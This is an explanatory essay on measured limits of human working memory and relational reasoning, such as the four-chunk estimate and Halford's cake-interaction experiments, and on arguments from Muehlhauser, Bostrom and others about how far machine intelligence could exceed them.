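# Human cognitive limits and how far intelligence could exceed them

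## The argument that human intelligence is far from the maximum

Human thought has limits that psychologists can measure. A person can keep only a few separate things in mind, relate only a few variables to one another, and act on only a small part of what the senses deliver. Someone who looks up a phone number and has to answer a question before dialling it, for example, will often need to look it up again. These limits seem odd for a brain with tens of billions of neurons. The usual figure is 86 billion, although, as Goriely notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), it comes from just four brains, and a later count of five others averaged 67 billion.

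Some writers, most of them concerned with artificial intelligence, conclude that human intelligence is well below what is possible, and that a mind without human limits would be far more capable than any person. Some also cite savants, who have a marked disability or developmental condition and one skill far above their general level, as a sign that even a human brain can exceed the usual limits. Reaching such a strong conclusion from the measured limits takes several steps.

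### Terms

*Working memory* keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks, such as the numbers 47 and 38 while they add them in their head. In *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, Finley (2025) writes that this information lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses it, and calls working memory's limited capacity "the major bottleneck of human cognition". In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) notes that people can easily repeat a sentence of four to six words but begin to struggle once the sentence becomes long and convoluted.

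*Long-term memory* is the store of everything a person knows or remembers from further back, such as the address of a childhood home. Finley describes its capacity as essentially unlimited, or limited only by how much a person can take in during a lifetime. The phone number was therefore lost because the small workspace ran out of room, not because the brain was full. The same person may know hundreds of faces and the words of many songs.

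A *chunk* is a group of elements that a person has learned to treat as one unit. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to a child who has just learned to read numbers, but one chunk to an adult who recognizes the year the Second World War ended. *Capacity* here means the number of chunks that working memory can hold, which researchers estimate at three to five in young adults. A ten-digit phone number is well over that limit unless parts of it are familiar.

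*Throughput* is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person takes in information and acts on it, as shown by their behaviour. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A typist copying a letter can see the whole page and its surroundings, but the keystrokes reflect only a few characters each second.

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, in one task or in general. Multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally has a lot of headroom, since a pocket calculator does it far better than people can. Noughts and crosses has none, because an adult who knows the game never loses and no opponent could do better. Calling the toss of a fair coin also has none, because no amount of intelligence would let someone be right more than half the time in the long run.

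### Five steps

The argument seldom appears in full. Laid out, it runs as follows.

1. Human thought has measurable limits.
2. Those limits come from biology and evolutionary history, and not from the nature of intelligence.
3. They restrict performance on tasks that matter.
4. A mind without them is possible.
5. Such a mind would be much more capable than any human.

Someone could accept the opening steps and still reject the last, and each step needs its own kind of evidence.

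Laboratory experiments can test whether these limits are real by measuring how many items people can hold in mind, how many variables they can relate at once, and how fast they can process information. If a measurement is about the same across people and materials, that is good evidence of a limit. The evidence is weaker if the result varies with every change of material or the apparent limit disappears with practice. The effect of practice is clearest in extreme cases, such as a student who learned to repeat 79 digits and champions of mental calculation.

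A biological origin is harder to establish. Ideally, one would identify a property of neurons, skulls or ancestral life that leads to this limit rather than a looser one. A proof that any system able to learn and reason needs a narrow workspace would count heavily against step 2. Psychologists disagree about why working memory is so small. Some think its contents decay unless the person refreshes them, some that they share a limited resource, and some that they interfere with one another. Decay within seconds seems to be a property of living tissue, but interference might affect any memory that stores several things in overlapping patterns, including an artificial one. Work on throughput is also relevant, because researchers have to explain where the bottleneck lies and what purpose it served.

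The argument assumes that cognitive limits restrict performance on tasks that matter. Working-memory capacity predicts school performance years later, according to *How Is Working Memory Training Likely to Influence Academic Performance?*, a survey of attempts to improve it. But this correlation leaves open whether children do better because they can hold more in mind, or whether both come from something else, such as better control of attention. The evidence would be stronger if training raised capacity and the trainees then improved at reasoning they had never practised, which psychologists call transfer. The assumption would be weaker if people could easily get round the limit by learning bigger chunks or writing things down. Studies of whether increasing working memory improves reasoning test the assumption directly, as do comparisons of reasoning with and without paper.

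A single good example would show that a mind without human cognitive limits is possible. One candidate is savants, some of whom can name the weekday of any date, while observers have credited others with seeing primes or recalling whole books. If a savant's brain escaped an ordinary limit, that would show that biology allows more. Savants would not be such an example if their skill rests on long practice and stored knowledge. Language models are the other candidate, because their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, can hold a whole book. However, it is unclear whether a model can use everything in the window as a person uses the few things in working memory.

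The last step is about size, and it does not follow from the one before. Removing one limit may achieve little if another lies close behind it. Computer engineers have an exact form of this point in Amdahl's law, which Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies to minds that run on computers. If a fraction *f* of a program's work can run on many processors at once, then *n* processors speed up the whole program by a factor of

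1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With *f* at 0.9, a hundred processors make the program about nine times faster. No number of processors makes it more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth of the work still has to be done step by step. The benefit of a larger working memory could be limited in the same way if good reasoning also had to wait for facts that nobody has gathered yet. Evidence for step 5 therefore has to come from comparing a machine with the best humans on the same task, using a scale that extends well beyond human scores. Chess offers the cleanest comparison, while forecasting is messier but closer to what people care about.

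### The lists of machine advantages

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) is a short, fairly pure statement of the view. Muehlhauser, who led an AI risk research institute in the early 2010s, regards the human level as an accident of evolution rather than "a natural plateau for intelligence". Its causes, he writes, include slow-firing neurons and the limit that a primate's birth canal places on skull size. He adds that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a village idiot is far larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, even though the second gap may seem vast.

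He then lists five ways in which a machine could pass human ability:

- **Speed.** Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, manage 75 metres per second at most. A machine can pass signals about four million times faster.
- **Serial depth.** The brain cannot rapidly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. A machine can combine long sequences with parallel work.
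- **Computational resources.** A machine could be the size of a building or a city.
- **Rationality.** Designers could build a machine around approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning, which human brains do not resemble.
- **Introspective access and editability.** People have almost no view of their own mental procedures and cannot easily change them. They have tricks such as the method of loci, in which a person pictures the things to remember along a familiar route. A machine could go much further.

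The speed figures compare components, so they apply to thinking only if someone has a procedure for the thinking in question. A pocket calculator's parts are also much faster than neurons, but it can only do arithmetic. Muehlhauser extends the comparison to general reasoning by analogy. Machines far outperform people at arithmetic, and he sees no reason in principle why they could not do so at technology design "by a similar margin". But arithmetic has a short, complete procedure that a machine need only run faster, and in 2011 nobody could write one for designing a new technology. Comparing a mouse with Einstein does not establish the margin either, because it covers only the lower part of the scale and does not show how far the scale extends above Einstein.

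Muehlhauser's list, which he calls partial, omits working memory. Sotala argued in 2012 that even if extra parallel hardware didn't make a mind faster, it might still give it "something like a greater working memory equivalent", so that it could follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in a decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also includes working memory among the advantages of digital minds, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks and warns that comparing it directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading. He is still confident about step 4 for this limit, considering it clear that digital minds could have larger working memories. He is more tentative about step 5, saying that a larger working memory "might" let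 a mind grasp intuitively what people can only work through by slow calculation.

Bostrom names cranial volume and metabolism as biological constraints on the number of neurons, and Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. But Bostrom also points out that a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human one, so volume cannot be the whole explanation. Neither Muehlhauser nor Bostrom derives the capacity of working memory from the brain's hardware. Slow neurons and a small skull might explain a slow brain with fewer neurons, but it is much less clear why they should limit working memory to four chunks rather than forty when the same brain stores a lifetime of knowledge without apparent difficulty.

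Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more recent version of the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. They calculate that even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, and it assumes that someone already knows how to make the machine do human-style thinking.

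### Three ways of being more intelligent

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest, and he distinguishes three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

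*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, compares these forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It also uses a simple task to show how the forms differ. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one.

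A larger working memory would be a step towards what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, and higher throughput would be closer to speed superintelligence. His collective superintelligence and several of the software advantages he lists, such as copying a mind or merging what the copies have learned, depend little on either. Machines could surpass humanity in these ways even if the argument from cognitive limits failed completely.

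Bostrom's definition of quality concerns what is possible in practice. In principle, a person with enough paper and time can carry out by hand any procedure that a computer can, so quality is arguably only speed. But a calculation that would take a person a million years is out of reach in practice. Bostrom does allow that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others. In his terms, they share the same *indirect reach* but differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each can do as it stands. He illustrates quality with the difference between humans and other animals. That comparison shows that such differences exist below the human level, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether another of the same size exists above it.

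### Some headroom, much headroom, headroom everywhere

A pocket calculator is enough to prove that there is some room above human ability. The stronger claim that this room is large is meaningless without a scale. For a task with a right answer, the scale could be the error rate, and for a contest, it could be how often one side beats the other. Being ten thousand times faster than a human does not imply being ten thousand times better at medicine or diplomacy.

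The strongest form of the claim, that there is large room for improvement over humans in every domain, is literally false because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Bostrom's phrase about domains of interest excludes such trivial cases. The serious challenge comes from important tasks that may be beyond any intellect, and long-range prediction is the leading candidate. Sotala replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit on prediction does not mean humans are close to it. Forecasting tests whether the room for improvement that chess can show in one closed game extends to an open world, where even a perfect reasoner would lack most of the relevant facts.

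Some people who worry about superintelligence don't rely on the claim that intelligence could far exceed the human level. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage overall. It cites the Spanish conquistadors as a group that turned fairly small advantages in technology and planning into dominance. The conquistadors had much the same brains as the people they conquered, so the example supports a link between small advantages and power but doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed the human level.

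## How many items a person can hold in mind

The best-known figure for working memory capacity is seven items. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made it famous. Miller had come across roughly the same number in two quite different kinds of experiment, but he suspected that there was nothing special about it.

One kind of experiment tests *absolute judgment*, the ability to identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it to. In Miller's main example, listeners heard tones one at a time and identified each by its number. They never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but with five or more they often went wrong. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried no more than about 2.5 bits of information, which is enough to tell about six tones apart. Spreading the tones over a wider range hardly helped. Someone who could identify five high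 tones in one series and five low tones in another still could not identify all ten in a mixed series.

Other simple qualities gave similar results, from 1.6 bits for the curvature of a line to 3.9 for the position of a pointer. The average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Miller could not explain people with absolute pitch, who can identify 50 or 60 tones, and he set them aside. Ordinary listeners could identify about 150 tones when the tones varied in six features at once, including loudness, duration and location. This helps explain how people can recognize hundreds of faces.

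The other kind of experiment measures *memory span*, the longest list that a person can repeat in order straight after hearing it. For digits, this is about seven. Span depends mostly on the number of items and much less on how much information each one contains. Miller first supposed that span, like absolute judgment, had a limit in bits. With that limit, people who can repeat seven decimal digits (23 bits, at 3.3 bits each) should manage 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a thousand, at about 10 bits each. They actually managed about nine binary digits and five words. Miller introduced the word "chunk" to distinguish the number of items from the number of bits.

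People can remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller describes an experiment that Sidney Smith ran on himself. Smith practised grouping binary digits as he heard them and renaming each group, so that 101, for example, became 5. He could repeat 12 of the new names, so with groups of three he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups, he could repeat about 40.

The two sevens measure different things, since one limit is in bits and the other is in chunks. Miller ended by suggesting that their resemblance was only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

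### From seven to four

Smith's 40 digits also show why memory span is a poor measure of capacity. A span test counts the digits a person repeats, without revealing how many chunks they were grouped into. Even an ordinary span of seven digits may involve some grouping or silent repetition.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that people can hold only three to five chunks in mind when they can't rehearse or group items. A person might recall eight items by silently rehearsing five while attending to the other three. Grouping can raise the total further. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are too many to hold separately, but an American who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

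Cowan looked for experiments that gave people little chance to rehearse or group items. In some, people saw a large array of items only briefly, or heard a list while attending to something else. In others, they had to keep repeating a single word while the list appeared, which prevented rehearsal. He also looked for sudden changes in performance. People take longer to count dots, and make more mistakes, once there are more than about four. Recall from long-term memory also shows signs of the limit. When people list as many members of a category as they can, such as fruits, they tend to name them in bursts of about four.

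Group averages in these experiments fell between three and five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) also gives three to five chunks for young adults. The figure is still used, for example in the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a report on a 2024 meeting about Cowan's work.

The weakest part of the argument is how Cowan counts chunks. Researchers can sometimes detect chunks directly, because people pause longer between them than within them, but Cowan acknowledges that few had tried. For most of the experiments, he had to assume that each item was one chunk, reasoning that the conditions should have prevented grouping. He argues that the similar results support this assumption. That is reasonable, since undetected grouping would probably have varied between tasks, but a direct count would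 be more convincing.

Cowan's account also implies that a person can combine only about four chunks into a new one, because they have to hold all of them in mind at once. But each chunk takes up only one place in mind however large it is, so chunks can grow without any obvious limit as long as they grow in small steps.

### Measuring capacity with coloured squares

The most common way to measure capacity today is a *change-detection* task, which Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe in detail. A trial goes like this:

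1. Several coloured squares appear on a screen for a fraction of a second.
2. The screen goes blank.
3. The squares reappear, either exactly as before or with one of them in a different colour.
4. A marker picks out one square. If any square has changed, it is this one.
5. The person says whether the marked square changed colour.

A *hit* is an answer of "changed" when the square did change, and a *false alarm* is the same answer when it did not. Cowan proposed estimating capacity, K, from the number of squares, N:

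K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The formula follows from a simple picture of the task. Suppose a person remembers K of the N squares. The marked square is one of these with probability K/N, and then the person answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "changed" with some probability *g*. This gives

hit rate = K/N + (1 − K/N)*g*

false-alarm rate = (1 − K/N)*g*

Subtracting one from the other removes the guesses and leaves K/N.

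As an invented example, if someone sees 8 squares per trial and has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, then K = 8 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 4. Under this model, the person remembered half of the squares and guessed "changed" 40% of the time when the marker pointed to one of the others.

The formula's estimate, K, can never exceed N, the number of squares shown, so an array of three squares cannot reveal a capacity of four. The formula also assumes that people always pay attention. Someone who remembers four squares but looks away on one trial in ten would get an estimate of only 3.6. A newer statistical method, which Morra and colleagues also use, estimates these lapses separately.

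Estimates for young adults often fall between three and four items, but some studies have found averages of nearly six. Viewing time may explain some of the variation. When Morra and colleagues showed the coloured squares for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, the estimates rose, which suggests that people used the extra time to group or recode the colours.

A rival tradition, which follows the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone, puts adult capacity at up to seven units. In one of its tests, people first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square. They then see figures that combine up to eight of these features and press a key for each one they notice. People can look at a figure repeatedly, so researchers use a model to estimate capacity from the score. The model treats attention as identical balls landing at random in boxes, with one box for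 each feature. A person with capacity *k* looks *k* times, with *k* units of attention each time, which makes *k*² balls. By this model, someone with a capacity of four should respond on average to between five and six features out of eight.

People's estimated capacity was about one unit higher on this test than on the one with briefly shown squares. Morra and colleagues think both tasks draw on the same capacity, but that comparing the two arrays of squares uses one unit, which Cowan's formula does not count. If so, some of the disagreement over the number is about whether to count the mental work a task requires as well as the items remembered.

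### Slots or a shared resource

The formula for K assumes that a person either remembers a square or has no information about it. Many researchers doubt this and think people remember something about every item, but less precisely as the number of items grows.

To compare these theories, researchers need a task that shows how wrong an answer is. In one such task, people see several coloured bars at different angles. After a delay, they see one bar again in grey and pick its original colour from a continuous colour wheel. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2024) explains what each theory predicts.

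According to the *slots* theory, a person has about four places in memory, each holding one item precisely. Someone who sees eight coloured bars should therefore get about half of the colours nearly right and guess the rest. A graph of the errors would have a narrow peak around zero on top of a flat layer of guesses. More bars would add to the guesses without making the peak wider.

In the *resource* theory, memory has no fixed number of places. All the items share a limited supply of something, such as attention, so each extra bar makes the memory of every colour a little less precise. The peak should get steadily wider, with no separate layer of guesses. But a very wide peak is almost flat, so very imprecise memories can look like guesses. People also sometimes report the colour of the wrong bar, which makes the graphs harder to interpret.

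If the resource theory is right, four is roughly the number of items at which memory becomes too imprecise for the usual tests, and a test that accepted rougher answers would give a higher number. Memory would still be limited, but not to a fixed number of items.

Soni and Frank combined the two theories in a neural network that models the prefrontal cortex, which holds information during a task, and the basal ganglia, which control what enters and leaves that store. The network has a fixed number of separate slots. It can also merge a new colour with a similar one it already holds, much as a shopper might remember "dairy" instead of milk and cheese. It uses rewards to learn when merging is worthwhile.

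When the network had two stores and two colours to remember, being able to merge colours made it slightly less precise. With three or four colours, the network guessed less often than a similar one that could not merge, and more of its answers were accurate. Merging also helped it remember colours that stayed separate. If two of three bars were shades of green, the greens could share one store and leave the other free for a red bar. Merging thus raised the network's *effective capacity*, the number of items it could retrieve in practice, without adding stores.

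This merging differs somewhat from the chunking that Miller described, because it always loses some detail to make room. A network that stores two shades of green as one has lost the difference between them. Learned chunks can let a person remember more without losing precision, since someone who remembers "FBI" can recover all three letters exactly.

### Remembering the words but not their places

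Oberauer (2019) argues that the limit applies to *bindings* rather than items. A binding is a temporary link between an item and its context, such as a word and its position in a list. In his experiments, two to eight words appeared one after another in a row of frames. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and participants had to choose the word that had been there from options that included other words from the list and words that had not been in it.

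Someone who wrongly picks a new word has forgotten which words were in the list, while someone who picks the wrong word from the list remembers the words but has lost track of where they were. People made more mistakes as the lists got longer, and in nearly all of the extra mistakes they picked a word from the wrong place in the list. This was true even when Oberauer drew every list from the same 16 words, so that participants had just seen the "new" words in earlier lists.

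He analysed the results with two statistical models. In both, memory for positions clearly worsened as the lists got longer. Memory for the words themselves fell slightly in one model, though the drop could be due to chance, and rose slightly in the other.

People may have recognized the words from long-term memory, in which case working memory could still have a separate limit on items. Oberauer accepts this possibility but replies that such a limit would not help explain the mistakes people make on ordinary tests, because long-term memory would compensate for it.

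Tests with coloured squares are harder for him to explain, because people often seem to lose the colours altogether. He answers that people can easily tell apart only about eight categories of colour. An array of eight distinct colours therefore includes nearly all of them, so knowing which colours appeared is of little use. This is plausible, but his own experiments used only words and involved 40 students in total.

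If Oberauer is right, a more capable mind would need to keep track of more new relations between items, not just store more items. Someone working out who owes money to whom in a group of friends gains little from remembering the names if they mix up the debts.

### Why the limit exists

None of the main explanations of the limit implies that every mind can hold only about four items, but some could apply to minds very different from human ones.

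*What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) checks three of these explanations against evidence on how accuracy falls as lists get longer, how delays and distractions affect memory, and how scores on different tests correlate.

If memories decay unless the person refreshes them, capacity is the amount that the person can refresh in time. Oberauer and colleagues consider this untenable for verbal material, but Cowan (2008), in *What are the differences between long-term, short-term, and working memory?*, described the evidence for decay as fairly encouraging. The question is hard to settle because a later item may have displaced one that seems to have faded. Decay would be the easiest limit for a machine to avoid. The main memory chips in most computers would lose their contents in a fraction of a second if a circuit didn't keep rewriting them.

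The **limited resources** explanation is that all the items in working memory share one supply, divided either into fixed portions, as in the slots theory, or in any proportion. Oberauer and colleagues think this is still possible but has difficulty accounting for several findings. The explanation applies loosely to every mind, since every mind has finite resources of some kind. But we can't use it to predict a machine's capacity unless we know what the resource is and how much of it the machine would have.

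**Interference.** If stored items overlap, someone trying to recall the third word in a list retrieves a blend of that word and its neighbours. Oberauer and colleagues think interference fits the evidence best, although this explanation has difficulties of its own. It also fits the finding that people mix up positions within a list. An artificial memory could have the same problem, but more storage units could reduce the overlap, and a computer can avoid it by keeping each item at a separate address. Overlap can also be useful, as in Soni and Frank's network, where it allows similar colours to share a store.

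A fourth explanation is that the brain can keep only a few patterns of activity apart at once. In *Working Memory Capacity*, the neuroscientists Miller and Buschman (2015) suggest that neurons form temporary networks by firing in rhythm with one another, and that only a few thoughts fit into each brain wave. (This is Earl Miller, not the George Miller known for the limit of seven items.) They note that nobody has confirmed why working memory is limited. If they are right, the limit comes from how brains coordinate neurons, and a machine that separated its contents in another way would not have it.

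Soni and Frank propose that the limit comes from the difficulty of learning to use the available space. The prefrontal cortex has far more clusters of neurons that could act as stores than the three or four items people can hold, so they doubt that a shortage of neurons causes the limit. To test whether more space would help, they compared a network that had eight stores but could not merge items with one that had only two stores but could. Both had to remember four colours. The larger network guessed slightly less often, but it did not recall the right colour precisely any more often. On average it read from 2.5 stores at once, so other colours interfered with its answers.

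The network learns how to store and retrieve colours from the reward it gets when it has to recall one, and that reward does not show which of its decisions was responsible. With more stores, there are more decisions to sort out. Soni and Frank add a formula for the chance that an untrained network with *n* stores puts one of N items somewhere, avoids overwriting it and then reads from the correct store:

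(*n* − 1)^(N − 1) / *n*^N

However, this gives weaker support than suggested. With four items, the chance is about 6% for two stores, 11% for four and 8% for eight, so adding stores does not steadily reduce it. The behavior of the trained networks is better evidence.

This difficulty could affect any mind that has to learn by trial and error how to use its own memory. Designers of an artificial mind could avoid it by building in rules for where to store each item and how to find it again. It is uncertain how well the simulations represent people. People can do the colour task after a short explanation and almost no practice, while the network had to learn it from scratch. Soni and Frank call their account of the human limit somewhat speculative.

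## Reasoning about four variables at once, and what paper adds

Remembering several facts is often easier than working out how they affect one another. Someone comparing two flats can remember each one's rent, size and journey to work, and still struggle to decide how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth if the flat is also smaller. The *relational complexity* of a problem is the number of variables a person must consider together to understand it. The best-known attempt to find the highest relational complexity people can manage used graphs about everyday topics, such as cakes.

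### One interaction, from two variables to four

Two variables *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose people rate cakes out of ten, and fresh cakes score higher than frozen ones by 1 point if they are chocolate and by 3 points if they are carrot. Freshness then adds 2 points more to carrot cakes than to chocolate ones. This is a two-way interaction, and it is easy to follow.

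Those cakes were plain. For iced cakes, freshness adds 2 points to a chocolate cake and 7 to a carrot cake, a gap of 5 points instead of 2. So flavour changes how much freshness matters, and icing makes that difference between flavours larger. This three-way interaction may take a second reading.

The fourth variable is whether the cake is rich or low-fat. All the cakes so far were rich. The table gives the number of points that freshness adds to each kind:

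| Kind of cake | Chocolate | Carrot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, plain | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rich, iced | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Low-fat, plain | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low-fat, iced | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Icing widens the gap by 3 points in rich cakes and by 1 point in low-fat ones. In words, icing increases the extent to which carrot flavour increases the preference for fresh cakes, and does so more for rich cakes than for low-fat ones. The table contains everything needed to check that sentence, but it is still hard to keep track of what the last "more" compares.

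### Testing people who read such graphs for a living

For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave problems of this kind to 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting such data. Each problem consisted of bar graphs and an incomplete verbal description, and participants had to choose the wording that matched the graphs.

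Adding a variable normally adds bars as well. If every variable has two values, a two-way interaction needs four bars, a three-way interaction eight and a four-way interaction sixteen. To keep the number of bars equal, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. They also kept the amount of text as similar as they could. A drop in performance would then be hard to blame on having more to read.

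Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, people did no better than chance. Their confidence also dropped as the problems became more complex, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a news release about the study. Participants working on the four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford's team concluded that people can process about four variables at once, at most.

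A later experiment with the cakes gives an idea of the size of the decline. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, tested 86 college students, who first saw worked examples and did practice problems. Each student then answered two problems of each type, choosing from four options. Their counts of right and wrong answers work out as follows:

| Type of problem | Correct answers | Average time |
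|---|---|---|
| Pair of two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Pair of three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

Although the students said they had known little about interactions beforehand, they did far better on the four-way problems than the 25% expected from guessing. This looks more like a gradual decline than a hard limit. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the finding that people could only guess at those comes from Halford's 30 participants.

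The text and graphs stayed on the screen until the students answered, so the difficulty did not come from having to memorize the data. It may have been that crowded graphs are hard to read. *Disentangling cognitive from perceptual load using relational complexity* (2021) concluded that Halford's task depends mainly on thinking, although the amount of visual information could still make it harder. This caveat matters most for the five-way problems, because a graph of five two-valued variables needs 32 bars.

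Language may also be part of the problem. A person could understand the pattern in the bars but fail to follow a sentence about an increase in an increase. Both experiments asked people to match a description to a graph, so neither can rule this out.

Scores hardly declined on a different task in Du and Sun's study, in which 220 students read statements such as "B is less than G" and put the letters in order without making notes. The average was 9.7 out of 10 with three letters and 9.5 with four. So four variables are not difficult in themselves. But a person can order letters by fitting them in one at a time, whereas an interaction between four variables only appears when all four are considered together. Anyone who ignored the richness of the cakes in the first table would miss the difference they were asked about.

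### How to count the variables

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) sets out the theory behind the experiment. It measures complexity by how many things a person must relate at once. "Bigger than" relates two things. Addition relates three numbers, any two of which determine the third. A proportion such as 2/3 = 4/6 relates four. A task is as complex as its most complex step, assuming that the person uses the least demanding strategy available. Counting peas takes many steps but has low complexity, because each step relates only a few things.

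They expected a limit of about four variables because people can hold about four chunks in mind. They argued that a variable is much like a chunk because each is a separate unit that can carry any amount of information. They also reported asking 30 experienced academics for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

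The two papers count variables differently, however. In 1998, Halford and his co-authors included the outcome (here, how much people like the cake), so a three-way interaction related four variables. The 2005 paper left the outcome out, so relating four variables took a four-way interaction. By the 1998 count, the academics were coping to some extent with five. The figure of four is therefore uncertain by about one, but this barely weakens the claim that the limit is low. Halford and his colleagues also describe it as a soft limit.

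Halford, Cowan and Andrews later proposed, in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (2007), that working memory and reasoning have related limits, one on the items a person keeps active and the other on the relations between them. The psychologist Gary Klein noticed that people who imagine how events will unfold rarely include more than about three causes. These similar numbers suggest a connection, but they may be a coincidence, as Miller's two sevens seem to have been.

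The theory gives a reason why each extra variable should make reasoning harder. If every variable can take *s* values, two separate relations between pairs of variables allow 2*s*² combinations, while one relation between four variables allows *s*⁴. With ten values each, that is 200 combinations compared with 10,000. In one of the neural networks that Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss, representing a relation between *k* variables takes about *n*^(*k* + 1) units, where *n* is the number of elements used to represent each value.

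In this model, a much bigger brain could relate only a few more variables. If *n* is 10, a network with a million times as many units could relate only six more. Brains may work in some other way, and a computer can avoid needing most of the extra units by listing only the combinations that actually occur.

### Chunking, splitting, and problems that resist both

People can understand things that involve more than four variables, partly through *conceptual chunking*, which combines several variables into one. Velocity is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial. A student can use velocity to understand acceleration, and then combine acceleration with mass to understand force, without ever considering more than four variables at once. But a chunk hides the relationship between the variables it combines, so to work out how the speed would change if the same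 journey took longer, the driver has to go back to distance and time. Chunks also take experience to build, so they are of little help with an unfamiliar problem.

The other way is to split the problem into steps. Halford and colleagues give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", which is grammatical but very hard to follow because a listener has to work out who saw, who met and who slept almost all at once. The difficulty goes away when it is split into three short sentences: "The man saw the girl. The girl met the boy. The boy slept."

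Halford and colleagues also discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? On paper, a person can call today *t*, so the day before yesterday is *t* − 2 and five days after that is *t* + 3. Friday is therefore three days away, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step is easy, but finding the steps takes effort, because a person has to grasp something of the whole puzzle to see where to divide it. Halford and colleagues argue that if a structure is too complex for someone to grasp, they cannot work out a procedure themselves and have to be taught one.

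Some relations lose information when a person splits them. In another of their examples, John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. A person can remember this as two lists, who plays what and where people play each game, because together they give back the original facts. But if Mark also plays soccer at the school, combining the lists wrongly suggests that John does too, since he plays soccer and people play soccer at the school. Adding a third list, of who plays where, doesn't help because John does go to the school for tennis, so the person, the game and the place have to be remembered together.

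Someone could get round this by naming each event ("Mark's school game") and linking the person, game and place to that name in pairs. Halford and colleagues reply that making up the name already means considering all three. Still, a relation that can't be split can be easy to write down, as the four facts here fit on four lines of a sheet of paper.

### Universal explainers

Halford made the much bolder claim in the University of Queensland release that people would not be able to understand the world if it had five dimensions. But mathematicians work with five-dimensional spaces all the time. They write each point as a list of five numbers and calculate distances with a longer version of the formula for a flat page. They can prove things about such a space without being able to picture it.

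With pencil and paper, someone who knows the method can also solve the cake problems in a few minutes, including those that academics could only guess at. They subtract the score for each frozen cake from the score for the matching fresh one, then subtract those differences from one another, and repeat until one number is left. For a four-way interaction, this takes 15 subtractions, starting from sixteen bars, and the final number gives the direction of the interaction. A five-way interaction takes 31 subtractions.

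The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that any mind could understand. Another mind might be faster or have more memory, but he thinks people can make up for that with paper, computers and time.

The theory of computation gives this view some support. In 1936, Alan Turing analysed what a person can calculate with pencil and paper. He assumed that the person could take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and had a limited number of states of mind. With enough paper and time, such a person could still carry out any step-by-step calculation. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described a universal machine, which can also carry out any such calculation, with only seven internal states and four symbols, so a small working memory does not prevent universality in this sense.

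Deutsch's claim goes further than Turing's, because coming up with an explanation is different from following a procedure. No theorem guarantees that people can find every explanation.

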